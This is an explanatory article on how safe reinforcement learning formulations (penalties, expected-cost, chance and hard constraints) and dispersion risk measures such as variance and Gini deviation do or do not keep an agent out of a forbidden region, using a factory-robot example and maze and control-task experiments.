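# Can risk measures keep a reinforcement learning agent out of forbidden regions?

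## What it means to forbid a region in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Many tasks also have a forbidden region, which is a set of states the agent must not enter. For example, a warehouse robot should be quick, but it must not drive through the area where people work.

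That prohibition can be formulated in several ways, which are not equivalent. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) review seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Another approach, from finance, treats risk as the spread of outcomes and penalises variance or a similar measure. Whether such a penalty can enforce a prohibition depends on exactly what the prohibition requires.

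### A robot on a factory floor

Take a wheeled robot that has to cross a factory floor with a restricted zone in the middle. Its state $s$ is its position and velocity, and its action $a$ is a motor command. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One attempt at the crossing is an episode. At every step $t$ the robot receives a reward $r_t$, say a bonus on arrival minus a small charge for each second, and the return is the sum over the episode:

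$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86. The discounted sum of rewards, $R$, differs from one episode to the next because a robot's wheels can slip, for example, and the policy may be random. The usual objective is the mean of $R$, $\mathbb{E}[R]$. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from state to state make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

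In most of the work on robots the policy is a neural network, and policy gradient methods train it. They run the current policy for a batch of episodes, then nudge the network's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline, roughly the return that is normal from that point. Actions that preceded a better return than normal become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version, clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one.

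### Entry and its probability

Call the restricted zone $F$. So far the reward does not depend on $F$ at all, so the robot needs a second signal. The safety cost $c_t$ equals 1 when $s_t$ lies in $F$ and 0 otherwise, and its sum over an episode, $N$, counts the steps inside the zone. The entry indicator $I$ equals 1 if the episode enters the zone at any point and 0 if it does not. The mean of the indicator is the entry probability:

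$$p = \mathbb{P}(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t) = \mathbb{E}[I]$$

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk the same way, as the probability of reaching an "error state". In their construction, reaching an error state ends the episode and incurs a single cost of 1, so the undiscounted total cost is either 0 or 1 and its mean is $p$. If entering a restricted zone doesn't end the episode, the same method still works as long as the state includes an extra bit that records whether the robot has already been inside.

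A robot that spends 30 steps in the zone has a step count of $N = 30$ but an indicator of $I = 1$. Since $N$ is never smaller than $I$, the average count is never smaller than $p$. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a limit on $p$ with a stricter limit on the average count. The replacement fails if the cost is discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an entry at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the total, so a robot could enter late in every episode and still have a low discounted cost.

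### Four routes, four rules

Suppose the robot has four routes across the floor. Route A is a long detour. Route B cuts through the zone. Route C goes around the zone through a passage that is sometimes crowded. Route D follows the edge of the zone, where a wheel slip puts the robot inside one time in ten. None of the returns includes a penalty for entering the zone.

| Route | Return | Mean return | Entry probability $p$ |
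|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 6 or 12, with equal chance | 9 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

Without any rule, B and D tie for first place. The weakest rule is a penalty in the reward. The designer picks a number $\lambda$ and trains the agent on

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R - \lambda C]$$

where $C$ is the total safety cost, either $N$ or $I$. Let it be $I$ here. With $\lambda = 5$, half of everything the robot can earn by the short route, B drops to 5 but D still scores 9.5 against 9 for C. The robot takes D and enters in a tenth of its episodes. Only when $\lambda$ exceeds 10 does C come out ahead, and that threshold is a fact about the returns: double them all and it becomes 20.

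Geibel and Wysotzki object that although a large negative reward will generally steer the policy away from error states, the probability of reaching one remains unknown. For a chemical plant, they also find it inappropriate to combine the harm from an explosion and the plant's yield in a single number. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that tuning such a penalty may require too many resources, and that a value fixed in advance may make the task unlearnable or the policy unsafe.

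An expected-cost constraint replaces the exchange rate with a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

A Markov decision process with a separate cost and a limit of this kind is called a constrained Markov decision process, and it is the standard framework of the field. Part of its appeal is computational. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) explains that the average cost is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, so the whole problem is a linear program when the dynamics are known.

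A limit on the average of $C$ can allow a route that enters the zone in every episode. Suppose $C$ is the number of steps spent in the zone and the limit is one step per episode. If route B clips a corner of the zone for a single step, it satisfies the constraint but enters every time. In general, a limit $d$ on the average undiscounted count guarantees that the probability of entry satisfies $p \le d$, which restricts $p$ only when $d$ is below 1.

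A limit on average damage also allows the damage to vary widely between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a toy problem in which moving left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and moving right ends the episode. If damage must stay at or below 5 in every episode, the best policy goes left five times, then right. If the limit applies only to the average, the optimal policy in the paper goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, but under the second, a sixth of episodes end with no damage, about a third end with more than 5, and about one in forty reaches 20 or more.

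A chance constraint puts the limit on the probability itself:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \le \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, route D is acceptable and B is not, however briefly B touches the zone. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this requirement is not equivalent to a limit on average cumulative cost. It is also harder to handle for general costs, because a limit on the probability that total cost exceeds a budget depends on the whole trajectory, and the set of acceptable policies is generally not convex. Lu and Yi give this as the reason such limits are considered difficult. A forbidden region is an easier case because the budget is zero. One bit of memory is enough to record whether the robot has entered the region, and the constraint becomes an expected-cost constraint on the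 entry indicator.

The middle of the order from weak to strong therefore depends on the cost and the limit. An expected-cost constraint is weaker than a chance constraint when its cost or limit is lenient, equivalent when the cost is $I$ and $d = \delta$, and stricter when the cost is the undiscounted step count and $d = \delta$.

Learning from such a sparse signal remains hard. Mestres and colleagues show that the policy gradient formula still holds when other bounded functions of the episode replace $R$, and the entry indicator $I$ is such a function. But at $p = 0.001$, $I$ has the same value in 999 of every 1,000 episodes on average, so a batch of ordinary size may contain no entries.

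The hard constraint is the literal reading of "never":

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad p = 0$$

The prohibition leaves A and C, and C has the higher mean return, 9 against 8. By obeying, the robot gets one unit less than it would from B or D. Barrier functions and some shields are meant to enforce a prohibition this strong. Barrier functions limit how fast a system may approach the edge of the safe set, while these shields use a model to block dangerous actions.

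### The multiplier as a price

Penalties and constraints look like rival designs, but the usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn it back into a penalty and let the size of the penalty move. The Lagrangian of the expected-cost problem is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

and the task becomes $\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda)$. Consider the inner minimum for a fixed policy. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a larger and larger $\lambda$ pushes $L$ down without end. If the policy respects the limit, the smallest value comes at $\lambda = 0$ or when the bracket is zero, and $L$ is just the mean return. The outer maximum therefore picks the best policy among those that respect the limit.

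In practice an algorithm alternates between the two variables. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, describes the common recipe, PPO-Lagrangian: PPO improves the policy on $L$ while the multiplier follows

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big)$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the average cost in the latest batch and $\eta$ a step size. The multiplier acts as a price on violation: it rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

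The four routes show which value the multiplier $\lambda$ approaches and why it may not settle there. Let $C$ be the entry indicator and $d = 0.05$. The best policy chooses routes C and D with equal probability, which gives a mean return of 9.5 and $p = 0.05$. The matching multiplier is 10, the value at which the two routes are equally good. If $\lambda$ starts low, the robot takes route D, whose entry rate of 0.1 is over the limit, so $\lambda$ slowly rises. Just above 10, the robot switches to route C, the entry rate drops to 0, and $\lambda$ slowly falls until the robot switches back. Over a long training run the entry rate may average 0.05, but each policy has a rate of either 0.1 or 0, so an engineer who stops the run gets a policy with one of those two rates.

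The method is poorly suited to the hard constraint. With $d = 0$, the term $\hat{C} - d$ can never be negative, so every entry into the region during training raises the penalty weight, which can never fall.

### When "never" is out of reach

A hard constraint can be impossible to satisfy even without noise. Suppose a robot is half a metre from the zone, heading for it at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second each second. It needs a full metre to stop, so it will enter the zone whatever it does. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can keep the agent out of the forbidden region for all time, whatever the disturbances. An agent can obey the constraint under every disturbance only if it starts inside that set.

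Noise may leave no policy that satisfies the hard constraint. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) studies a system on a line whose next position is $ax + bu + w$, where $x$ is the current position, $u$ the control and $w$ random noise. The position must stay between two edges. If $w$ follows a Gaussian (bell curve) distribution, it has no largest value, so the next position may fall outside the edges whatever $u$ is chosen. Then $p$ is above zero for every policy, even if the designer knows $a$ and $b$ exactly.

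Schiffer and Janson relax the requirement to stay inside the allowed region to a chance constraint, under which the probability of ever leaving over $T$ steps may be at most $\delta$. One way to meet this constraint is to divide $\delta$ equally among the steps and the two edges, and to keep the predicted next position far enough inside that the noise crosses each edge with probability at most $\delta/(2T)$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the required margin is 3.9 standard deviations of the noise over 100 steps and 4.9 over 10,000 steps. If the noise in a robot's position has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the robot would have to aim about 8 centimetres inside its corridor in the first case and 10 in the second, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger margin.

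How far this matters depends on the source of the noise. If the noise can never exceed some bound $\bar{w}$, a margin of $\bar{w}$ at each edge restores the hard constraint, provided the controls are strong enough to hold it. Wheel slip plausibly has such a bound, but errors in the robot's estimate of its own position may not. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points to disturbances without a known bound in robots that locate themselves by Kalman filtering (a standard way to combine noisy sensor readings) or that build a map as they go. Some guarantees over unlimited time are still possible with unbounded noise. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) shows that if the state settles towards a safe resting point and the disturbances fade as it does, the chance of a first violation can shrink fast enough over time for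 the total to stay below $\delta$.

Testing alone cannot show that $p = 0$. At 95 per cent confidence, a thousand episodes without an entry are still compatible with an entry probability of up to about 0.003. A claim that the robot will never enter the region has to rest on a model of the robot and its noise.

All four rules include the region $F$ in their formulas, through either the safety cost or the entry indicator. Among the formulations outside their main scheme, Wachi and colleagues also list a limit on the variance of the return, which they consider particularly useful in finance. Variance is a dispersion measure, which means it measures how widely outcomes are spread. Geibel and Wysotzki had earlier warned that a policy with small variance can have a large probability of reaching an error state. Is a criterion on the spread of outcomes a fifth way to forbid entry, or is it a rule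 about something else?

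## Penalising spread: a maze with one noisy square

Penalising spread comes from portfolio management, where an investor may accept a lower average return in exchange for a steadier one. In reinforcement learning, the same trade can lead an agent to avoid a square on a grid, which to an observer looks much like obeying a prohibition. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, built a small maze where it is easy to see whether an agent makes that trade.

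### Two paths to the goal

The maze is a grid of six by six squares with some walls. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, moves up, down, left or right, and has at most 100 moves to reach a goal square that pays 20. Every other move earns −1, with one exception. A red square on the shortest path pays −15, −1 or 13, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Its mean is

$$0.4 \times (-15) + 0.2 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 13 = -1,$$

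the same as for any ordinary square. An agent that maximises mean return therefore has no reason to avoid it and takes the short path.

The longer path goes around the red square. It takes ten moves at −1 each and a final move onto the goal, so its undiscounted return is always 10. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.999, which hardly matters over so few moves. Luo and colleagues adapted the maze from an earlier one and made it more symmetric, because an agent in the original might favour one route simply for being shorter or having more openings.

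To put numbers on the choice, suppose that the short path takes seven moves. Its return is then 0, 14 or 28, with a mean of 14, and an agent that goes the long way gives up 4 on average in exchange for certainty. Whether it should do so depends on the objective

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\, D[R]$$

where $D$ is a dispersion measure and $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer fixes before training. The penalty applies to the return itself. Neither the safety cost nor the entry indicator appears in the formula, so the agent can learn about the red square only through the payoffs there.

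### Nine measures of spread

Variance is the usual choice for $D$, but there are many others. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine measures. In the table, $X$ is the return, $X'$ an independent second draw of it, $\mu$ its mean and $m$ its median. The last column gives each measure's value for the short path, using the percentiles and tail fraction from that paper's experiments.

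| Measure | Definition | Short path |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | $\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)^2]$ | 156.8 |
| Standard deviation | square root of the variance | 12.5 |
| Gini deviation | $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lvert X-X'\rvert$ | 6.72 |
| Mean deviation | $\mathbb{E}\lvert X-\mu\rvert$ | 11.2 |
| Mean-median deviation | $\mathbb{E}\lvert X-m\rvert$ | 11.2 |
| Semi-variance | as variance, but outcomes above $\mu$ count as zero | 78.4 |
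| Semi-deviation | square root of the semi-variance | 8.85 |
| Inter-quantile range | 90th percentile minus 10th percentile | 28 |
| CVaR deviation | $\mu$ minus the average of the worst fifth of outcomes | 14 |

On the long path all nine measures are zero, so penalising any of them can make that path win if $\lambda$ is large enough. In the seven-move example, the long path wins under the Gini deviation once $6.72\lambda$ exceeds 4, at $\lambda \approx 0.6$. Under variance, $\lambda = 0.026$ is enough.

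CVaR deviation is slightly unusual among the measures listed because, for $\lambda$ below 1, penalising it gives a weighted average of ordinary and bad-case performance. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fifth, and the deviation is the mean minus the CVaR. The objective is therefore $\text{mean} - \lambda(\text{mean} - \text{CVaR})$, which equals $(1-\lambda)\,\text{mean} + \lambda\,\text{CVaR}$.

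### Why variance trains badly

Penalties on variance remain in use. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) adopts the mean-minus-variance objective and, to keep learning stable, subtracts a clipped estimate of spread from the value of each action. The need for clipping is easier to understand from the policy gradient. For variance it is

$$\nabla \mathrm{Var}[R] = \nabla \mathbb{E}[R^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[R]\,\nabla \mathbb{E}[R].$$

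The algorithm estimates the first term by multiplying each episode's contribution by the square of its return. If the designer raises the goal reward from 20 to 40, the return on the long path rises from 10 to 30 and its square from 100 to 900, while the variance of the return stays at zero. The two terms of the gradient should cancel, but in a batch of 50 episodes they cancel only roughly, and the remainder grows with the size of the returns.

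The second term is a product of two averages, and estimating both from the same episodes gives a biased result. The straightforward remedy is double sampling, or using a separate set of episodes for each average. Luo and colleagues did this in their variance baseline by splitting every batch in half.

Shrinking all the rewards to avoid large squared values can change which policy is best. Dividing every reward by 100 divides the mean return by 100 but the variance by 10,000. In the seven-move example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the short path originally scores $14 - 15.68 = -1.68$ and the long path scores 10, so the agent should go around the red square. After the division, the short path scores about 0.138 and the long path 0.1, so the agent should go through it. The Gini deviation shrinks by the same factor as the mean, so penalising it instead of the variance keeps the ranking of the two paths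 the same.

The standard deviation also scales this way, which makes it a possible repair, but computing its gradient on the long path means dividing by zero. As Luo (2024) points out in *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk*, the gradient is that of the variance divided by twice the standard deviation, which is zero on that path.

Variance also counts good luck as risk, which better estimation cannot fix. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an agent whose return is running more than 5 above the mean can raise its score by throwing reward away, provided its policy can depend on past rewards. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related tendency, rejecting a large but uncertain gain, as a well-known flaw of the mean-variance criterion, and tests a corrected version on a grid. The correction helped only a little. At moderately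 low risk aversion, the best path still included two pointless vertical steps before the end, and at moderately high risk aversion it included a horizontal round trip.

### Per-step variance

Some methods sidestep the variance of the return and penalise the variance of the individual rewards, $\mathrm{Var}[r]$. There is a justification for this, since $\mathrm{Var}[R] \le \mathrm{Var}[r]/(1-\gamma)^2$, so a small per-step variance forces the return to be steady. The converse fails badly. The long path always yields the same eleven rewards, ten of −1 and one goal reward $g$, and with equal weight on each of them

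$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \frac{10\,(g+1)^2}{121}.$$

This is 10 for $g = 10$, about 36.4 for $g = 20$, and about 139 for $g = 40$. The return on this path has no randomness, yet the measured "risk" rises almost fourfold when the designer doubles the goal reward from 10 to 20.

Penalising spread can teach the agent to avoid the goal. One method of this kind, mean-variance policy iteration, replaces each reward $r$ with $r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda r y$, where $y$ is the average reward per step under the current policy. Luo and colleagues traced what happens in the maze with $\lambda = 0.2$ and an untrained policy, for which $y$ is about −0.1. A goal reward of 20 becomes −60.7. Taking the long path to the goal then gives a total of about −70, which is still better than the total of about −95 from wandering until the limit of 100 moves. The red square now gives −32.5 on average, so the agent takes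 the long path as intended. But a goal reward of 40 becomes −281.5, and the agent does best by staying away from the goal.

### The Gini deviation and its gradient

The Gini deviation is half the mean absolute difference between two draws, so it uses distances where variance uses squared distances. This definition has to be rewritten in another form before it is clear how to train a policy on the Gini deviation.

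For any two numbers, $\lvert X - X'\rvert = 2\max(X, X') - X - X'$. Halving this and taking the mean gives

$$\mathrm{GD}[X] = \mathbb{E}[\max(X, X')] - \mathbb{E}[X].$$

Now let $q(\alpha)$ be the quantile function, the return that a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes do not exceed. The mean is the plain average of $q(\alpha)$ over all $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The larger of two draws lies below a given quantile only if both draws do, which has probability $\alpha^2$, so $\mathbb{E}[\max(X,X')]$ is the average of $q(\alpha)$ with weight $2\alpha$. Subtracting one from the other,

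$$\mathrm{GD}[X] = \int_0^1 (2\alpha - 1)\, q(\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

Luo and colleagues reach the same formula through the signed Choquet integral, a general way to write risk metrics by reweighting probabilities. The Gini deviation is a weighted average of outcomes, with weight −1 on the worst, 0 on the median and +1 on the best. For the red square, the formula again gives 6.72.

The formula also gives the weight of each outcome in the full objective. The outcome at level $\alpha$ has weight $1 - \lambda(2\alpha - 1)$, which falls to $1 - \lambda$ for the best outcomes. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best outcomes have negative weights, and only then can improving an outcome lower the score. The 2023 maze used $\lambda = 1.2$. At that setting, an agent with an otherwise certain return would refuse a free ticket with a one in ten chance of winning 100, because the ticket adds 10 to the mean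 and 9 to the Gini deviation, which changes the score by $10 - 1.2 \times 9 = -0.8$.

Training needs the gradient of this integral with respect to the policy's parameters. When the parameters change, the probability density $f$ of the return changes, and each quantile has to move so that the same fraction $\alpha$ of episodes still lies below it. That condition determines the gradient of $q(\alpha)$. Substituting it into the integral and swapping the order of integration gives

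$$\nabla \mathrm{GD}[R] = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla \log f(R) \int_R^b \big(2F(t) - 1\big)\,dt\Big]$$

where $F(t)$ is the fraction of episodes with a return of at most $t$, and $b$ is an upper bound on the return. The estimate from sampled episodes then takes four steps:

1. Run $n$ episodes with the current policy and sort their returns, $R_1 \le R_2 \le \dots \le R_n$.
2. Approximate $F$ by a staircase that equals $j/n$ between $R_j$ and $R_{j+1}$, and use $R_n$ as the bound $b$.
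3. For each episode $i$, add up the integral from its own return to the top: $\eta_i = \sum_{j=i}^{n-1} \big(\tfrac{2j}{n} - 1\big)(R_{j+1} - R_j)$.
4. Replace $\nabla \log f(R_i)$ with the sum of $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the episode, multiply by $-\eta_i$, and average over the first $n-1$ episodes. The best episode drops out because its integral is zero.

The last step makes the same replacement as ordinary policy gradients. This works because the policy's parameters affect which actions the agent takes but not how the maze responds to them.

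Suppose a batch contains four episodes with returns 0, 10, 14 and 28. The one with return 10 took the long path and the other three took the short one. The gaps between neighbouring returns are 10, 4 and 14, and the factors $2j/n - 1$ are −½, 0 and ½. This gives $\eta = 2, 7, 7, 0$ without squaring any return. Since the objective subtracts the Gini deviation, the penalty raises the probability of each episode's actions in proportion to its $\eta$. The long path has an $\eta$ of 7, while the short path averages 3. Probabilities must add up to one, so the update moves the agent towards the long path.

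In their 2025 study, Luo and colleagues improve on this estimate. They show that the integral of $F$ from $R$ to $b$ equals $b - \mathbb{E}[\max(R', R)]$, where $R'$ is the return of another episode. The algorithm can therefore compare each episode with every other one and average the larger return of each pair, without building a staircase. For a fixed $b$, the result is unbiased. In the experiments, $b$ was the largest return in the batch, which reintroduces a small bias because $b$ then depends on the same episodes.

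Both papers misstate how the Gini deviation relates to variance. They print Glasser's inequality as $\mathrm{Var}[X] \ge \sqrt3\,\mathrm{GD}[X]$, and the 2023 paper concludes that the Gini deviation is a lower bound on the variance. The inequality holds for the standard deviation instead. Pham proves it in the form $\mathbb{E}\lvert X - X'\rvert \le \tfrac{2}{\sqrt3}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[X]}$, with equality only for a uniform variable. The printed version fails for a variable that is uniform on $[0,1]$, whose variance is $1/12 \approx 0.083$ while $\sqrt3$ times its Gini deviation is $\sqrt3/6 \approx 0.289$. It cannot hold in general, because variance and Gini deviation scale differently when the unit changes. The gradient does not use the inequality, and the printed version is true whenever the standard deviation is at least 1, as it is on the short path.

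### Doubling the goal reward

In their main test in 2023, Luo and colleagues raised the goal reward from 20 to 40 and changed nothing else in the maze. The spread of each path's return stays the same, so an agent averse to spread should behave as before. They trained each method with ten random seeds and recorded the share of episodes so far in which the agent had taken the long path.

At a goal reward of 20, the direct mean-variance method with double sampling learned the long path. Of two older variance methods that avoid double sampling, one never learned to reach the goal and the other took the long path much less often than the Gini method. At a goal reward of 40, the direct method also failed to reach the goal. Mean-variance policy iteration found the long path at 20 but failed at 40, for the reason given earlier. The Gini method learned the long path at both rewards.

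This is good evidence that variance methods are sensitive to the scale of the reward, but weaker evidence that no setting would have worked. The paper searched over three learning rates and three or four values of $\lambda$ for each method, but it lists one chosen setting per method for the maze, not one for each goal reward, so retuning at a goal reward of 40 might have helped. Still, having to retune whenever the goal reward changes is a real drawback, which the Gini method is meant to avoid.

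A larger test on LunarLander, where a simulated craft has to land gently, gave similar results. A successful landing earns a reward of 100, and in the modified version, landing on the right half of the ground adds random noise to the reward with a standard deviation of 90. None of the variance methods learned a reasonable landing policy. The Gini method got about the same return as an agent with no penalty and landed on the left more often. Luo later tried the standard deviation on the same task and got far better returns than with variance, but the agent showed no clear preference for the left.

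Per-step variance worked better on three simulated robots with a noisy zone at a fixed location, where the agent learned to stay out of the zone. The noise there directly affects individual rewards, so penalising their variance keeps the agent away. The method failed in two other tasks, where the noise faded as the robot moved forward and the agent should have run as far as possible.

### Other kinds of noise, other tasks

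In the 2025 comparison, Luo and colleagues tested four kinds of noise on the red square: Gaussian noise; Pareto noise, which has a long tail of large losses; uniform noise between −25 and 23; and noise mostly between −2 and 0, with rare outliers near −56 and 54. Over ten seeds, they found that variance and semi-variance again gave unstable updates. Measurements under Gaussian noise confirmed that the gradients for these two measures fluctuated far more than those for the others.

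The agent found the long path with all seven remaining measures, though less reliably with some than with others. CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation and semi-deviation were steady under all four kinds of noise. The standard deviation did well only when the noise was Gaussian or close to it. Learning was slow with the inter-quantile range when the noise had rare outliers, because these lie beyond the 10th and 90th percentiles and so barely affect the measure. This is worrying for anyone interested in forbidden regions, since a rare disaster is the kind of event that such a range leaves out.

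The next experiments used three standard control tasks, again with ten seeds each. In InvertedPendulum, a cart balances a pole, and in HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot runs. In both tasks, the agent observes its own position.

| Task | Where the reward is noisy | Standard deviation of the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | landing on the right half | 100, once | CVaR, Gini, mean and semi-deviation: over 80% of landings on the left; standard and mean-median deviation: below 60% |
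| InvertedPendulum | position above 0.01 | 10 per step | the same four learned to stay out, Gini a little slower; inter-quantile range learned late |
| HalfCheetah | position below −0.5 | 50 per step | seven measures avoided the zone more than plain PPO; inter-quantile range did best, then Gini and CVaR deviation |

Variance and semi-variance failed to learn a reasonable policy in either robot task. The inter-quantile range, which was very sensitive to $\lambda$ in the maze, came first in HalfCheetah, so the ranking of the measures depends on the task. Only CVaR deviation and Gini deviation did well in every task.

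In these three tasks, the agent could avoid the noisy region without giving up much reward. The noise has a mean of zero, so landing on the left gives the same average reward as landing on the right. The cart can balance its pole just as well on the quiet side. For HalfCheetah, Luo and colleagues changed the reward so that the robot is rewarded for running away from the start in either direction, and the agent can run the other way. With seven of the nine measures, it even got more reward than plain PPO. The penalty therefore only had to settle a choice between equally rewarding options. The maze is a little harder because the detour takes extra moves, but avoiding a restricted zone on a factory floor may mean giving up a shortcut that saves far more.

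A dispersion measure can also be used to encourage spread in returns. *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) trains a simulated humanoid on several risk metrics, including Gini deviation, and reports a mean return of 124.8 with a standard deviation of 24.7. It attributes the thick tails of the result to the algorithm learning to maximise a quantity closely related to variance. Training with Gini deviation therefore does not guarantee caution, and the sign in front of $\lambda$ has to be checked first.

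### What the avoidance rates measure

In all of these experiments, the reported rate is how often an agent avoided a place where its reward was random. The agent was not told that the place was off limits, and only the noise distinguished it from other places. If the red square gave a reward of exactly −1 every time, the objective would treat it like any other square.

Unlike a chance constraint, the penalty also set no limit on visits. The designer picks $\lambda$, trains the agent and finds out afterwards how often it went in. The candidates for $\lambda$ ran from 0.1 to 1.5 in the maze and from 0.02 to 0.15 in HalfCheetah, but the designer can't tell from these values what entry probability to expect. A left-landing rate just above 80 per cent is compatible with nearly one landing in five on the noisy side. That would break the limit of $\delta = 0.1$ that admitted the robot's route along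 the edge of the restricted zone, and it falls far short of a hard constraint.

Luo and colleagues state that they have no proof that their methods converge. Even such a proof would not limit how often the agent enters the forbidden region, because the objective with $\lambda$ contains no bound on entries. They also mention that similar noise in some other robot tasks made learning fail with and without a risk penalty, so the successes come from tasks in which the agent could learn despite the noise. An engineer whose trained policy makes too many entries can raise $\lambda$, train again and count again. With the Gini deviation, however, the agent may start turning down free gains once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

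## Why spread misses a region that is entered every time

In the maze, agents avoided a square because its reward varied. A designer who wants to forbid a region could apply the same dispersion measures to the entry indicator $I$ instead of the return, so that the penalty concerns the region itself. But a robot that enters the region in every episode has no spread in its entries.

### The spread of a yes-or-no event

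Because $I$ is either 0 or 1, $I^2$ equals $I$, and the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[I] = \mathbb{E}[I^2] - \mathbb{E}[I]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The Gini deviation is half the mean of $\lvert I - I'\rvert$, where $I$ and $I'$ come from two independent episodes. This difference is 1 if exactly one of the episodes enters the region, which has probability $2p(1-p)$, and 0 otherwise, so the Gini deviation is again $p(1-p)$.

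Both measures are therefore zero at $p = 0$, rise to 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and fall back to zero at $p = 1$. A designer who wants an entry probability of at most 0.01 might cap the spread at $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$. This cap allows every $p$ up to 0.01, but also every $p$ from 0.99 to 1.

Minimising the spread can also train the agent to enter the region more often. The slope of $p(1-p)$ is $1 - 2p$, which is negative when $p$ is above one half. A policy that enters in 60 per cent of episodes has a spread of 0.24, and entering in 70 per cent reduces it to 0.21.

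Other dispersion measures have different curves, but they are also zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. The CVaR deviation over the worst fifth of episodes equals $4p$ up to $p = 0.2$ and $1 - p$ above that. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles is zero whenever $p$ is below 0.1 or above 0.9, so it is also zero for a robot that enters once in eleven episodes. No dispersion measure can distinguish always entering ($I = 1$) from never entering ($I = 0$), because the two differ by a constant, and adding a constant by definition leaves dispersion unchanged.

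### Charging for entry

The designer can instead keep the dispersion measure on the return and subtract a penalty $k$ when the robot enters the zone. The return becomes $R - kI$, and the robot maximises the mean of this return minus $\lambda$ times its variance. The table gives the mean for the four routes across the factory floor, with the variance in brackets.

| Route | Entry probability | $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 5$ |
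|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, long detour | 0 | 8 (0) | 8 (0) | 8 (0) |
| B, through the zone | 1 | 9 (0) | 7 (0) | 5 (0) |
| C, crowded passage | 0 | 9 (9) | 9 (9) | 9 (9) |
| D, along the edge | 0.1 | 9.9 (0.09) | 9.7 (0.81) | 9.5 (2.25) |

With $k = 1$, route B returns exactly 9 in every episode and beats route A for every $\lambda$. More risk aversion can make the robot enter the region more often. Up to $\lambda = 10$, it prefers route D, which enters in a tenth of episodes. Beyond that, the penalty for D's small variance exceeds 0.9, so the robot switches to B and enters every time.

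With $k = 3$, route B loses to A because its mean is lower. Both routes have zero variance, so the spread term doesn't affect their ranking. But it heavily penalizes route C, which never enters the zone. At $\lambda = 0.5$, C scores $9 - 4.5 = 4.5$, less than B scores at any of the three entry penalties.

Spread does deter entry when the entry is uncertain. With $k = 5$, a robot that considers only the mean still takes route D. D has a variance of 2.25, so it scores below A once $\lambda$ exceeds 2/3, and the robot stays out of the zone. But the robot gives up more reward than it needs to, because C also obeys the prohibition and earns more on average than A.

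### What a risk measure should satisfy

Finance has a standard list of properties for risk measures. Artzner and colleagues proposed it in 1999 and called measures with these properties coherent. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, make the case for the same properties in robotics. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that demands a deposit before a robot may operate. The robot's future cost $Z$ is random and expressed in money, and the risk $\rho(Z)$ is the size of the deposit. Four properties then look reasonable:

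- **Monotonicity.** If $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$. A car that costs less than another in both sunshine and rain should not need a larger deposit.
- **Translation invariance.** $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$. A certain extra charge raises the deposit by exactly that charge.
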